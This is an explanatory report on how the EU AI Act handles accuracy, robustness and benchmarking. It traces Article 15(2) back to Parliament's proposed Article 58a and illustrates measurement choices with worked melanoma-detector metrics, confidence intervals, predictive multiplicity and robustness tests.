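# Benchmarks and measurement methods for AI in the EU AI Act: Article 58a and Article 15(2)

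## What the AI Act requires on accuracy and what it leaves open

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act prohibits certain practices, imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI models (models able to do many different tasks), and sets its most detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Those systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, but the Act gives no figure for that level and no method for measuring it. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed an Article 58a, under which a new AI Office and benchmarking authorities would jointly develop ways to measure AI systems. Article 15(2) of the final text instead gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the task of encouraging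 benchmarks and measurement methodologies.

### Which systems count as high-risk

An AI system is normally high-risk under the Act if its maker intends it for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, in fields that include education, law enforcement and public services. A system is also high-risk if it is a product that EU product-safety law already regulates, or a safety component of one, and the product must pass an assessment by an independent body before sale. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that checks pictures of moles for melanoma, a skin cancer. Such software would probably be high-risk, because EU law treats it as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

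In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the product route. Under the Regulation, a component that serves only convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Regulation also treats machinery separately, requiring the Commission to write matching AI requirements into the machinery rules. It postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

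Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems that reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and whose performance on all three stays steady for as long as the system exists. Robustness is how well a system keeps performing despite errors, faults, inconsistencies or changed conditions. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve it. Providers of systems that keep learning after sale must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later operations.

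The requirement then depends on what "appropriate" means. *Recital 74*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, ties the word to the generally acknowledged state of the art and to the system's intended purpose, which includes the specific conditions of use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider therefore partly sets the standard its own system must meet. For example, the same mole-checking software could be sold to dermatologists as a second opinion or to the public as a substitute for seeing a doctor, and an error rate that is tolerable in one use may not be in the other.

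### Accuracy as fitness for purpose

In machine learning, "accuracy" usually has a narrow meaning, here called statistical accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, give the usual formula:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

TP and TN are true positives and true negatives, the cases a system gets right. FP and FN are false positives (false alarms) and false negatives (misses). Statistical accuracy is misleading when one outcome is rare. Suppose that 2 moles in every 1,000 are melanomas. A program that always answers "no melanoma" has a statistical accuracy of 99.8 per cent but never finds a cancer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that one skin cancer app has advertised the same percentage.

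The Act uses "accuracy" more broadly than the statistical term, but does not define it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which asks European standards bodies to write technical standards for high-risk AI, defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task for which its makers designed it. The decision warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which it calls "one of several possible metrics".

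The distinction is older than the Act. In 2020 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a group of 52 experts that the Commission had set up in 2018, finished *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a set of questions organisations could use to check their own systems. The list places accuracy under technical robustness and safety. Wei and colleagues, who read the Act's accuracy rule as derived from the group's guidelines, point to a footnote in those guidelines. According to the footnote, accuracy is "only one performance metric" and may not suit the application, and false positives, false negatives or the F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) may serve better. The Commission's draft law did not include the footnote. In early 2022 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) objected that the draft relied on accuracy metrics, and gave cancer diagnosis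 as a case where a high score could hide a fatal rate of missed cases. ICCL credits the Commission with addressing the objection in the standardisation request.

The standardisation request binds the people who write the standards, and its definition of accuracy applies "for the purpose of these specifications". A court interpreting Article 15 could in principle read the word differently, but it probably would not. Under Recital 74, accuracy is measured against the intended purpose, and Article 15(3) refers to "accuracy metrics" in the plural, which would be odd if accuracy were itself a single metric.

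### Why the Act gives no number

EU product laws normally don't set figures such as a minimum accuracy level. Under the New Legislative Framework, the common template for EU product-safety legislation, a law sets only "essential requirements", which are results to achieve or risks to address. Technical detail goes into harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request. The European Commission (2022), in its guide to EU product rules known as the Blue Guide, explains that these standards turn essential requirements into detailed specifications, methods of measurement and, in some cases, numerical values. Standards bodies can revise a standard without reopening the law, so the law can stay in place as technology changes. The AI Act also covers systems that do very different jobs, and no single percentage could be right for both a system used in schools and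 a cancer detector.

Under the template, an essential requirement should be precise enough for providers and authorities to judge compliance even where no standard exists. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that "appropriate" accuracy meets this condition as well as the requirements for machinery or lifts do, because AI models are statistical and someone has to decide which errors matter most. They expect the standards to supply procedures and leave the hard judgements to providers and, ultimately, enforcement agencies. The European Commission went somewhat further in its request, asking for specifications "ensuring an appropriate level of accuracy" and, where justified, for tools and metrics to measure particular kinds of system against "suitably defined levels". The standards could therefore include numbers for specific uses, if the standards bodies can agree on them.

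### From requirement to standard to assessment

The standards bodies for the AI Act are CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standardisation. The Commission's request specifies which legal requirements the standards must cover and lists ten areas, two of which are accuracy and robustness. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Commission officials attend the meetings as counsellors and observers. They do not draft the standards. Each finished standard must include an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act and lists any relevant requirements the standard does not cover.

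A finished standard has no special legal effect until the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission first checks the standard against the law, and can refuse it or accept it with restrictions. After publication, under Article 40 of the AI Act, the systems of providers who follow the standard are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. This "presumption of conformity" does not extend to other requirements. A decision on measuring instruments (European Commission, 2025) applies the same presumption to instruments that follow the standards cited for them.

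Following a standard is voluntary. A provider may prove compliance by other means, but must then build and defend the proof alone. Even with the presumption of conformity, manufacturers must still assess all the risks of their product and work out which requirements apply to it, as the European Commission stresses in the Blue Guide. Member States and the European Parliament can challenge a standard, and the Commission may then withdraw the reference to it, which ends the presumption. The presumption attaches only to the European version cited in the Official Journal, so an international standard with nearly the same text does not provide it.

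A system must undergo a conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the requirements, before it is sold. Most providers may do this themselves. Others need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for the work. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently involve one. AI in regulated products follows the procedure set by the product law, with the AI requirements added.

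In that last group, some product laws let manufacturers skip the outside assessor if they have applied harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council kept that option for products containing high-risk AI in the 2026 version of Article 43(3), but only for manufacturers who have also applied harmonised standards, or "common specifications" that the Commission adopts as a substitute, for all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A manufacturer who had done so for every requirement except accuracy would still need the outside assessor.

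### What providers must declare and document

Providers have to put their accuracy figures in two places. One is the instructions for use, which go to deployers, the organisations that use the system. Article 15(3) of the AI Act requires these instructions to declare the system's accuracy levels and the relevant accuracy metrics, and Recital 74 urges providers to avoid misleading statements there.

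The other is the technical documentation, which authorities and notified bodies use to judge compliance. Annex IV sets its minimum contents. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' summary of points 2 to 4, a provider must list the metrics it used to measure accuracy and explain why they are appropriate for the specific system. It must also give the overall accuracy it expects and the accuracy for the particular persons or groups on whom the system will be used. For a melanoma detector, this could mean separate results for different skin tones, since average accuracy can be high even if the software does badly on a minority of patients.

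The 2026 amendments did not change the wording of Article 15 or Annex IV, but the revised Article 11(1) allows small and medium-sized enterprises, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", to supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form. The Commission must draw up this form, and notified bodies must accept it. A new Article 2(13) could matter more in the long run. It requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product legislation already gives equivalent or higher protection, so that particular requirements of the Act, including Article 15, can apply in a limited form to products covered by that legislation.

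These duties open a provider's choices to inspection but do not dictate them. The maker of the program that never finds a melanoma could write "statistical accuracy: 99.8 per cent" in the instructions and so declare a metric and a level under Article 15(3). It would have more difficulty with Annex IV, which requires it to explain why that metric suits a cancer detector. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that neither the Act nor any existing technical standard prescribes which metric to use in which context, or what form the justification should take. Two honest providers could test similar products on different images and report different metrics, leaving a hospital unable to tell which product is better.

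### Standards, benchmarks, methodologies and thresholds

Recital 74 cites two EU directives on legal metrology, one on weighing instruments and one on measuring instruments in general. Metrology is the science of measurement, which covers units, reference materials, calibration and uncertainty. It dealt with a similar problem in the trade of goods sold by weight. Most countries have a national metrology institute, such as Germany's Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt. The institute maintains the country's most exact version of units such as the kilogram, compares it with those of other countries, and calibrates the reference weights of other laboratories, which then calibrate further weights. When an inspector tests a grocer's scale, the test weights trace back to the institute through an unbroken chain of comparisons, each with a stated uncertainty.

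The scale also helps distinguish terms that discussions of AI measurement often confuse. Under Directive 2014/31/EU on weighing instruments, an ordinary shop scale with 5-gram divisions may be off by at most 2.5 grams on a 2-kilogram load when an inspector first verifies it. That limit is an acceptance threshold, the minimum performance that counts as good enough. Legislators were able to write it into the law itself because a gram is the same in every shop. The inspector's procedure (which weights to use, in what order, how to account for uncertainty) is a measurement methodology. A standard is a document agreed in a recognised standards body, and it can contain a methodology, a threshold, both or neither.

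A benchmark is a fixed task, data set and scoring rule used to compare different systems. For melanoma detectors, it might be 10,000 images of moles with confirmed diagnoses and a rule for scoring the answers. A hospital can use it to compare two products on the same test, but doing well on it does not make either one fit to use. The best detector in a ranking may still miss too many cancers, and the images may not resemble the hospital's own patients. A measurement methodology therefore has to specify how to choose test cases that represent the people on whom the system will be used, and how to state the uncertainty of the result. Deciding whether the result is good enough requires a threshold, but Article 15(2) mentions only benchmarks and measurement methodologies, not thresholds.

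## From a proposed benchmarking authority to Article 15(2)

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no clause on benchmarks. Article 15 of that draft already required an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and its second paragraph obliged providers to declare their accuracy metrics, a duty now in Article 15(3). The Commission left the method of measurement to harmonised standards or, if those were missing or inadequate, to common specifications that it could adopt itself.

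### The proposal for a European authority

The idea of a separate measuring body appears in the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (3 March 2022). Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member, drafted it as the committee's rapporteur. The committee was advising the two committees that led Parliament's work on the Act.

Maydell saw "one big gap" in Article 15 because no accuracy metrics existed at European level to guide developers. She argued that standards bodies establish what the standard should be, while benchmarking organisations have to establish how developers meet it and how to measure the result. She overstated this division of labour, since standards can also contain methods of measurement. But a benchmark also needs people to keep its data set up to date and run the tests. Her two models, both bodies with technical staff, were the Laboratoire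 national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), France's national metrology and testing laboratory, and a software metrics group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose name the draft gets slightly wrong.

Three of her amendments (8, 58 and 100) gave the task to the European Artificial Intelligence Board, the advisory body of national supervisory authorities that the Commission had proposed. The Board "shall work to set up a common European authority on benchmarking", bringing together national metrology and benchmarking authorities. The authority would deal with how to measure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and could be a new "European Benchmarking Institute" or a subgroup of the Board.

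Under the Commission's proposal the Board could create subgroups on its own, whereas a new EU institute with staff and a budget would have needed further legislation. The amendments therefore obliged the Board to work towards an authority but did not create one, and they set no deadline. Maydell also wanted to soften the requirement to an "appropriate reasonably expected level" of accuracy, because market expectations differ for software and hardware. The committee did not adopt that change.

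### The committee settles for guidance

By June 2022 the amendments no longer included the authority. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), which 61 members voted for, would instead have the Board "bring together national metrology and benchmarking authorities and provide non-binding guidance" on measuring accuracy and robustness. It moved cybersecurity to a separate paragraph involving the EU's cybersecurity agency.

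The committee gave no reason for dropping the authority. Maydell's introduction to the opinion still includes a call for such an authority, but this is probably left over from the draft, since the introduction also refers to "this draft opinion". The committee added to the recital on accuracy that those who define accuracy metrics should aim primarily to reduce the system's risks, and that a provider's declared metrics are not proof of how the system will perform later.

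The committee also wrote benchmarking into an annex on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments where companies can try out AI systems before selling them. The sandbox programme was to support tools for "testing, benchmarking, assessing and explaining dimensions of AI systems". This provision changed less than the committee's other benchmarking proposals before becoming law, and the quoted words are now in Article 58(2) of the Act, which lists what the Commission's rules for sandboxes must ensure.

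### Parliament's text of June 2023

The European Parliament adopted its position on the whole Act on 14 June 2023. Amendment 322 inserted the committee's paragraph almost word for word as Article 15(1a). It made the AI Office responsible instead of the Board, and required the Office to bring together "national and international" authorities, where the committee had mentioned only national ones. Parliament wanted the AI Office to be an independent EU body with its own legal personality, an executive director, and a management board on which only the national supervisory authorities could vote. The Commission department now called the AI Office is a different body.

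Amendment 85 rewrote Recital 49 to match. The new recital states that organisations already exist to set standards, but that "coordination on benchmarking is needed" to establish how to measure the characteristics those standards cover. It refers to measuring "performance and robustness", while the article refers to "accuracy and robustness". Nothing suggests that Parliament meant the two to differ in scope.

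Amendments 551 and 552 added a new Article 58a in its own section, headed "European Authorities on benchmarking". Those authorities were to work with the AI Office, and closely with international partners, on affordable "guidance and capabilities" for measuring and benchmarking AI systems. The article was broader than Article 15(1a), which concerned only guidance on the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems. Article 58a covered AI systems and components of every kind, "in particular" foundation models (the large models that the final Act calls general-purpose AI models), and any aspect of them relevant to complying with the Act or enforcing it. It also required "capabilities", which Parliament did not define but which presumably meant the test data, software, laboratories and staff needed to carry out measurements.

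Article 58a had a serious drafting flaw. It gave the work to the "European authorities on benchmarking referred to in Article 15 (1a)", but Article 15(1a) creates no European authorities and mentions only national and international ones. The phrase would fit the authority that Maydell had proposed and the committee had dropped, so whoever drafted Article 58a may have had the earlier text in mind, though no document confirms this.

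A court would probably have taken the phrase to mean the authorities that the AI Office brought together, but it would still have been unclear who had a duty. Parliament provided no way to designate a benchmarking authority, although in the next article it gave each Member State three months from the Act's entry into force to designate a supervisory authority. An EU regulation also cannot impose tasks on international organisations. The AI Office was the only identifiable body with a duty under Article 58a, and it had to perform that duty "jointly" with partners who might have declined.

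Article 15(1a) also had a broken reference. The AI Office was to provide its guidance "as set out in Article 56, paragraph 2, point (a)". In the Commission's proposal, Article 56(2) listed the purposes of the Board's advice. Point (a) concerned cooperation between national authorities and the Commission, and guidance came under point (b), so the reference was already a poor fit when the industry committee wrote it in 2022. Parliament then replaced the opening words of Article 56(2) with a sentence about the AI Office's secretariat, funding and staff, but did not delete the points that followed. As a result, point (a) no longer followed from the text before it. The AI Office's tasks were listed in a new Article 56b, and none of its 19 points mentioned measurement or benchmarking.

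Lawyers could have corrected the reference to Article 56 when they edited the final text. The gap in Article 58a was harder to fix because someone first had to decide which authorities would do the work.

### The negotiations

Parliament, the Council (which represents the national governments) and the Commission negotiated the final text in trilogues. The first meeting immediately followed Parliament's vote, and the fifth began on 6 December 2023. The Council's Spanish Presidency listed twelve topics that needed a political decision at the fifth meeting in a note of 24 November, part of the file *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023). The list included prohibited practices, exceptions for law enforcement, foundation models and governance, but not benchmarking. The accompanying comparison of texts marks the paragraphs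 of Article 15 on robustness and cybersecurity as ready for confirmation. Officials probably settled the measurement clause at technical level too.

The Presidency did not explain in that note, or in its follow-up note of 28 November (Council of the European Union, 2023), why a duty to encourage should replace a duty to provide guidance and build capabilities. In the follow-up note, it did justify putting the AI Office inside the Commission as "the most effective use of resources". The Office would enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, while national authorities would continue to supervise AI systems.

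Article 15(2) now addresses the Commission because the independent body in Parliament's text had been dropped. That does not explain why the verb is weaker. The governments may have been unwilling to pay for new testing capabilities, or may have wanted to leave measurement methods to the standards bodies, but the Presidency mentioned neither reason.

The number 58a went to an unrelated article on an advisory forum of stakeholders, but the Presidency's list of tasks for the Board did mention benchmarks. Parliament had wanted the AI Office to help market operators and authorities reach "common criteria and a shared understanding" of the Act's concepts. The Presidency gave this task to the Board and added "including by contributing to the development of benchmarks". Article 66 of the final Act keeps this as a task the Board may carry out.

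### The wording of Article 15(2)

Article 15(2) of the adopted *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies", in cooperation with relevant stakeholders and organisations "such as metrology and benchmarking authorities". It opens with the same words as Parliament's Article 15(1a), "To address the technical aspects of how to measure the appropriate levels", so it is the successor of that article, which itself came from the industry committee's paragraph of 2022. None of its wording is specific to Article 58a. The negotiators also widened its subject beyond accuracy and robustness to include "any other relevant performance metrics".

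| Text | Who acts | Task | Systems covered | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Nobody | None | None | None |
| Draft committee opinion, March 2022 | AI Board | Work to set up a benchmarking authority | High-risk | Duty to work towards a result |
| Final committee opinion, June 2022 | AI Board | Bring national authorities together and give guidance | High-risk | Duty to give non-binding guidance |
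| Parliament, Article 15(1a), June 2023 | Independent AI Office | Bring national and international authorities together and give guidance | High-risk | Duty to give non-binding guidance |
| Parliament, Article 58a, June 2023 | AI Office and undefined "European authorities" | Develop guidance and capabilities to measure and benchmark | All, in particular foundation models | Duty to develop them; the results bind nobody |
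| Final Act, Article 15(2), 2024 | Commission | Encourage benchmarks and measurement methodologies | High-risk | Duty to encourage, with wide discretion |

Recital 74 repeats the task for "AI systems" in general and adds that the Commission should collaborate with international partners working on metrology and measurement indicators for AI. The recital can help a court interpret Article 15(2), but it does not extend the Commission's duty, because recitals have no binding force of their own, as the EU's Court of Justice has long held.

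### What the Commission must do and what it may decline

The word "shall" in Article 15(2) creates an obligation, so the Commission would breach it by doing nothing. But the Commission only has to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and "as appropriate" lets it choose the means, the timing and the kinds of system. It could fund research, convene national laboratories or organise a competition between measurement methods. It need not build or fund a benchmark, or endorse an existing one. It must cooperate with relevant organisations, but "such as" means that no particular metrology institute can insist on taking part. The clause sets no deadline and requires no report.

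Enforcement would be difficult. Under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a Member State or another EU institution can ask the Court of Justice to declare that the Commission has unlawfully failed to act. Total inaction might be enough. If the Commission had done anything, however modest, the applicant would have to show that the law required a further step, which the words "as appropriate" make very hard. A company would have a weaker case still, because it can sue only if the Commission has failed to address a binding act to it, and encouragement is not a binding act.

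A provider therefore cannot use Article 15(2) to demand a benchmark for its product. It also cannot delay compliance until one exists, because the Article 15(1) duty to reach an appropriate level of accuracy does not depend on the Commission's work. A good score on a benchmark that the Commission has encouraged creates no presumption of conformity, which comes only from harmonised standards and common specifications. By the same logic, an authority could not find a provider in breach merely for ignoring such a benchmark.

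Benchmarks could still affect providers indirectly. What counts as "appropriate" depends partly on the state of the art, and results on a widely accepted benchmark are evidence of it. If most melanoma detectors found 95 per cent of the cancers in an accepted set of images, the maker of one that found 80 per cent would have to explain why that was appropriate. A provider could also cite the benchmark in its technical documentation to justify its choice of metric. And a standards body could write the benchmark into a harmonised standard, which could give it legal effect.

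Parliament's text would not have given providers much firmer legal protection, since the AI Office's guidance would not have been binding either. The larger difference is that Parliament's Article 15(1a) obliged a named body to produce guidance, and anyone could have checked whether it had, while Article 15(2) does not guarantee the public any document. Article 15(2) is at least workable, because it does not depend on authorities that nobody had designated.

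### Where the foundation-model clause went

Article 58a singled out foundation models, but Article 15(2) covers them only when they are part of a high-risk system. The final Act regulates them in a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. Several provisions in that chapter involve benchmarks or evaluation, but their similarity to Article 58a does not show that they are based on it.

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk", and falls under stricter rules, if it has high-impact capabilities, which must be evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". This phrase already appears in the Presidency's proposal of 28 November 2023. The Presidency described that proposal as a merger of the Council's Article 4b, on general-purpose AI systems, with Parliament's Article 28b, on the duties of foundation-model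 developers, and did not mention Article 58a.

In practice, a model's classification depends largely on the amount of computation used to train it. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a tenth of the figure the Presidency had proposed. Article 51(3) requires the Commission, when necessary, to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts, which are binding secondary legislation. Benchmarks for general-purpose models can thus become part of the law in a way that Article 15(2) does not provide for. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities. In the Presidency's draft of that list, this criterion was simply "performance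 benchmarks".

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Presidency had proposed the evaluation duty for every general-purpose model, and the final Act narrowed it to those with systemic risk. The duty can be traced to Article 28b of Parliament's text, which required developers to assess their foundation models by methods such as evaluation with independent experts. Article 58a, by contrast, covered the means of measurement that public bodies would develop.

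Article 92 comes closer to that idea by allowing the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model itself, either when the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts for the work and request access to the model, including its source code. However, the article does not require the AI Office to develop methods that others can use.

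The wording closest to Article 58a is in a Commission decision outside the Act, adopted on 24 January 2024, weeks after the political agreement. The decision set up the AI Office within the Commission's administration and gave it the task of "developing tools, methodologies and benchmarks for evaluating capabilities of general-purpose AI models", in particular very large ones with systemic risks. As in Article 58a, a public body develops the means of measurement and gives priority to the most powerful models. But the Office has no benchmarking authorities as joint partners, its task does not extend to high-risk systems, and the Commission can change the decision without Parliament's consent. Parliament's proposal may have influenced the decision, but the similar wording is the only evidence that it did.

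For AI systems, as opposed to models, Article 84 is the closest counterpart to the "capabilities" of Article 58a. It requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures", which carry out tests for national authorities, develop methods of analysis and give independent technical advice. In its note of 28 November, the Presidency traced this provision to the "Union testing facilities" in the Council's position of December 2022, adopted six months before Parliament voted on Article 58a.

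## How accuracy and robustness can be measured

According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, showing that a system is accurate enough requires four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to measure them on, and what score to accept. Each choice is partly technical and partly a judgement about which harms matter most.

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a clinic tries two programs on the same 10,000 people, 20 of whom have melanoma. Program A always answers "no melanoma". Program B flags 18 of the 20 people with melanoma, but also 499 of the 9,980 people without it.

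### Choosing metrics

Three other common metrics use the same counts as statistical accuracy, namely true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN):

sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers usually call recall, is the share of melanomas that the program finds. Specificity is the share of people without melanoma whom it clears. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

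| Metric | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical accuracy | 99.8% | 94.99% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 90% |
| Specificity | 100% | 95% |
| Precision | Undefined (no alarms) | 3.5% |

Program B has good sensitivity but poor precision, with about 28 false alarms for every melanoma it finds. That may be tolerable if an alarm leads to a quick look by a dermatologist, but not if it leads to surgery.

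Precision also depends on how common the disease is. In a specialist clinic where 2,000 of 10,000 patients had melanoma, a program with the same sensitivity and specificity would find 1,800 cases and raise 400 false alarms, so its precision would be 82 per cent. A provider could honestly publish either figure, so a declared precision means little unless the provider also states the share of patients who had the disease.

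Many medical programs give a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be to trigger action. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains how this cut-off reflects a judgement about which errors are acceptable. It uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors who choose advanced surgery at a probability of 10 per cent or more accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries gave cut-offs between 5 and 40 per cent, which correspond to 19 and 1.5 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, a more than tenfold difference.

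Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting a measure such as net benefit, which includes this trade-off in the score. Net benefit is calculated by dividing the number of false positives by the number that one true positive is worth, then subtracting the result from the number of true positives. If finding a melanoma is worth 9 false alarms, Program B scores 18 − 499/9, or about −37 per 10,000 people, and the clinic would do better to refer nobody. If it is worth 50 false alarms, the score is about +8 and the program is useful. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues caution that such weights assume a patient's death can be traded against the efficiency of a health service, which some ethicists reject. Statistical accuracy has the same problem, because it gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight.

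### Balancing several metrics

Providers often combine metrics into one number, which is easier to compare with a threshold but hides the trade-off between them. Balanced accuracy, for instance, is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and for Program B it is 92.5 per cent. A version with 95 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity would have the same score, even though it would find one more melanoma and raise 499 more false alarms.

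The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity, and equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Program B scores only 0.067 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula leaves out true negatives, so the 9,481 people whom the program correctly cleared do not affect the score. Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures on two criteria: whether a model with the correct probabilities gets the best expected score, and whether the measure either describes statistical performance alone or properly accounts for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure that failed both. Developers can use a variant of F1 that gives more weight to sensitivity or precision, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the weight has a non-linear effect, so outsiders can't easily tell what priority the developer set.

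Researchers disagree about another popular summary, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that AUROC can be misleading when the disease is very rare. Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling it misleading, because it measures only how well a model ranks patients and was never meant to account for the consequences of errors. But good ranking is not enough. In their example, dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91, but doctors using the usual cut-off would then advise even the women at highest risk against advanced surgery.

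Both groups want providers to report more than one figure. An assessor can then see what the system does well and badly, although someone must still decide how good each figure has to be.

### Measuring on representative data

Program B found 18 of 20 melanomas, but 20 cases are too few to establish its sensitivity precisely. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For an observed share p among n cases, its limits are:

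(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, the formula gives a 95 per cent interval, meaning that about 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way from repeated tests would contain the true value. For 18 of 20, the interval runs from about 70 to 97 per cent. For 180 of 200, the observed sensitivity is the same, but the interval narrows to about 85 to 93 per cent. This precision depends on the number of melanomas, not the 10,000 people tested. At the example's rate of 20 melanomas per 10,000 people, a clinic would have to screen 100,000 people to find 200.

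Developers can save effort by adding cancer cases to the test set. Precision then no longer reflects ordinary use, and sensitivity does so only if the added cancers are as hard to spot as those in ordinary use. Results can also become uncertain again when providers report them for subgroups. If 20 of the 200 melanomas were in people with dark skin, the result for that group would be as uncertain as the original result.

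A larger sample does not help if it is unrepresentative. Developers commonly use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics, such as age and sex, the same in the training and test data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that this becomes difficult with several characteristics. A test set can have the right proportions of women and of Black patients but too few Black women to reveal that a program fails for them. The researchers also recommend considering a split by patient instead of by image when the data include several pictures of the same person. Otherwise, a program may score well because the test includes moles from patients whose images were used in training.

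The best check on all this is a test on data from a different place or period than the training data. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX this way on 894 women recruited after the model's developers had finished collecting data. They estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new test sets at random from the existing one and seeing how much the score varies, and got an interval of 0.89 to 0.93 for the AUROC. Neither bootstrapping nor the Wilson formula can correct for patients who are missing from the data.

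### When an average hides unreliable individual results

Two programs can each find 18 of the same 20 melanomas but miss different patients. Those patients' results depend on which program the clinic bought. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when many models have similar overall accuracy but disagree about individuals.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose measuring the disagreement directly. A developer trains many models, keeps those whose statistical accuracy is close to the best, and compares their answers for each person. If n₁ models answer "yes" and n₀ answer "no", then:

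conflict ratio = min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀)

The conflict ratio is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. A second measure, δ-ambiguity, is the share of people whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen level δ.

The method is practical only if a manageable number of models reveals most of the conflicts. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested this on US survey data, using decision trees (models that reach an answer through a series of simple questions) to predict whether a person had a job. They compared six ways of training a set of 253 trees. The trees revealed the fewest conflicts when they were all trained on the same sample of 7,000 people. Trees trained on random redraws from that sample did about as well as trees that each received 7,000 new people. A developer therefore needs to vary the training data as well as the model's settings, but can do this without a huge data set.

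They then used COMPAS, a data set on reoffending in the United States, for which an existing algorithm can list every sufficiently accurate decision tree of a simple kind. The full list of more than 2 million trees gave conflicting predictions for about 52 per cent of people. A set of only 500 trees gave conflicting predictions for about 48 per cent.

These percentages are less alarming than they sound, because a person is counted if even one model gives a different prediction. The employment experiment also defined "close to the best" generously, including models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the top model, which was right 77.6 per cent of the time. Models trained on the same flawed data can also all make the same mistake, so the conflict ratio is more useful for finding doubtful cases than for certifying that the rest are correct.

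Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest that providers give deployers a tool for calculating the ratio, and that deployers have a human examine cases with high conflict. They argue that the Act's documentation duties cover performance for individuals as well as groups. But a provider cannot know before sale whom its system will assess. Frohnapfel and colleagues accept that their advice to deployers goes beyond what the Act requires.

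### What a robustness test must specify

A claim that a system is "robust" is incomplete unless the provider says what should stay stable and under which changes. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls these "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". A test must also specify the system's operating environment and how much deterioration is tolerable. A usable claim might be that a melanoma detector's sensitivity falls by no more than 3 percentage points when patients take the photographs at home in poor light.

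Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies of similar image-recognition models to show how much robustness tests can differ. One model detected kidney cancer in tissue images. Its developers tested it against six kinds of adversarial attack, which are small, deliberate changes to an image meant to cause an error, at three strengths each. The other model looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on American ones to see whether it would work in a different population. Both groups compared AUROC before and after the images changed. Passing one test would reveal little about performance on the other, so a single "robustness score" for medical imaging would be misleading.

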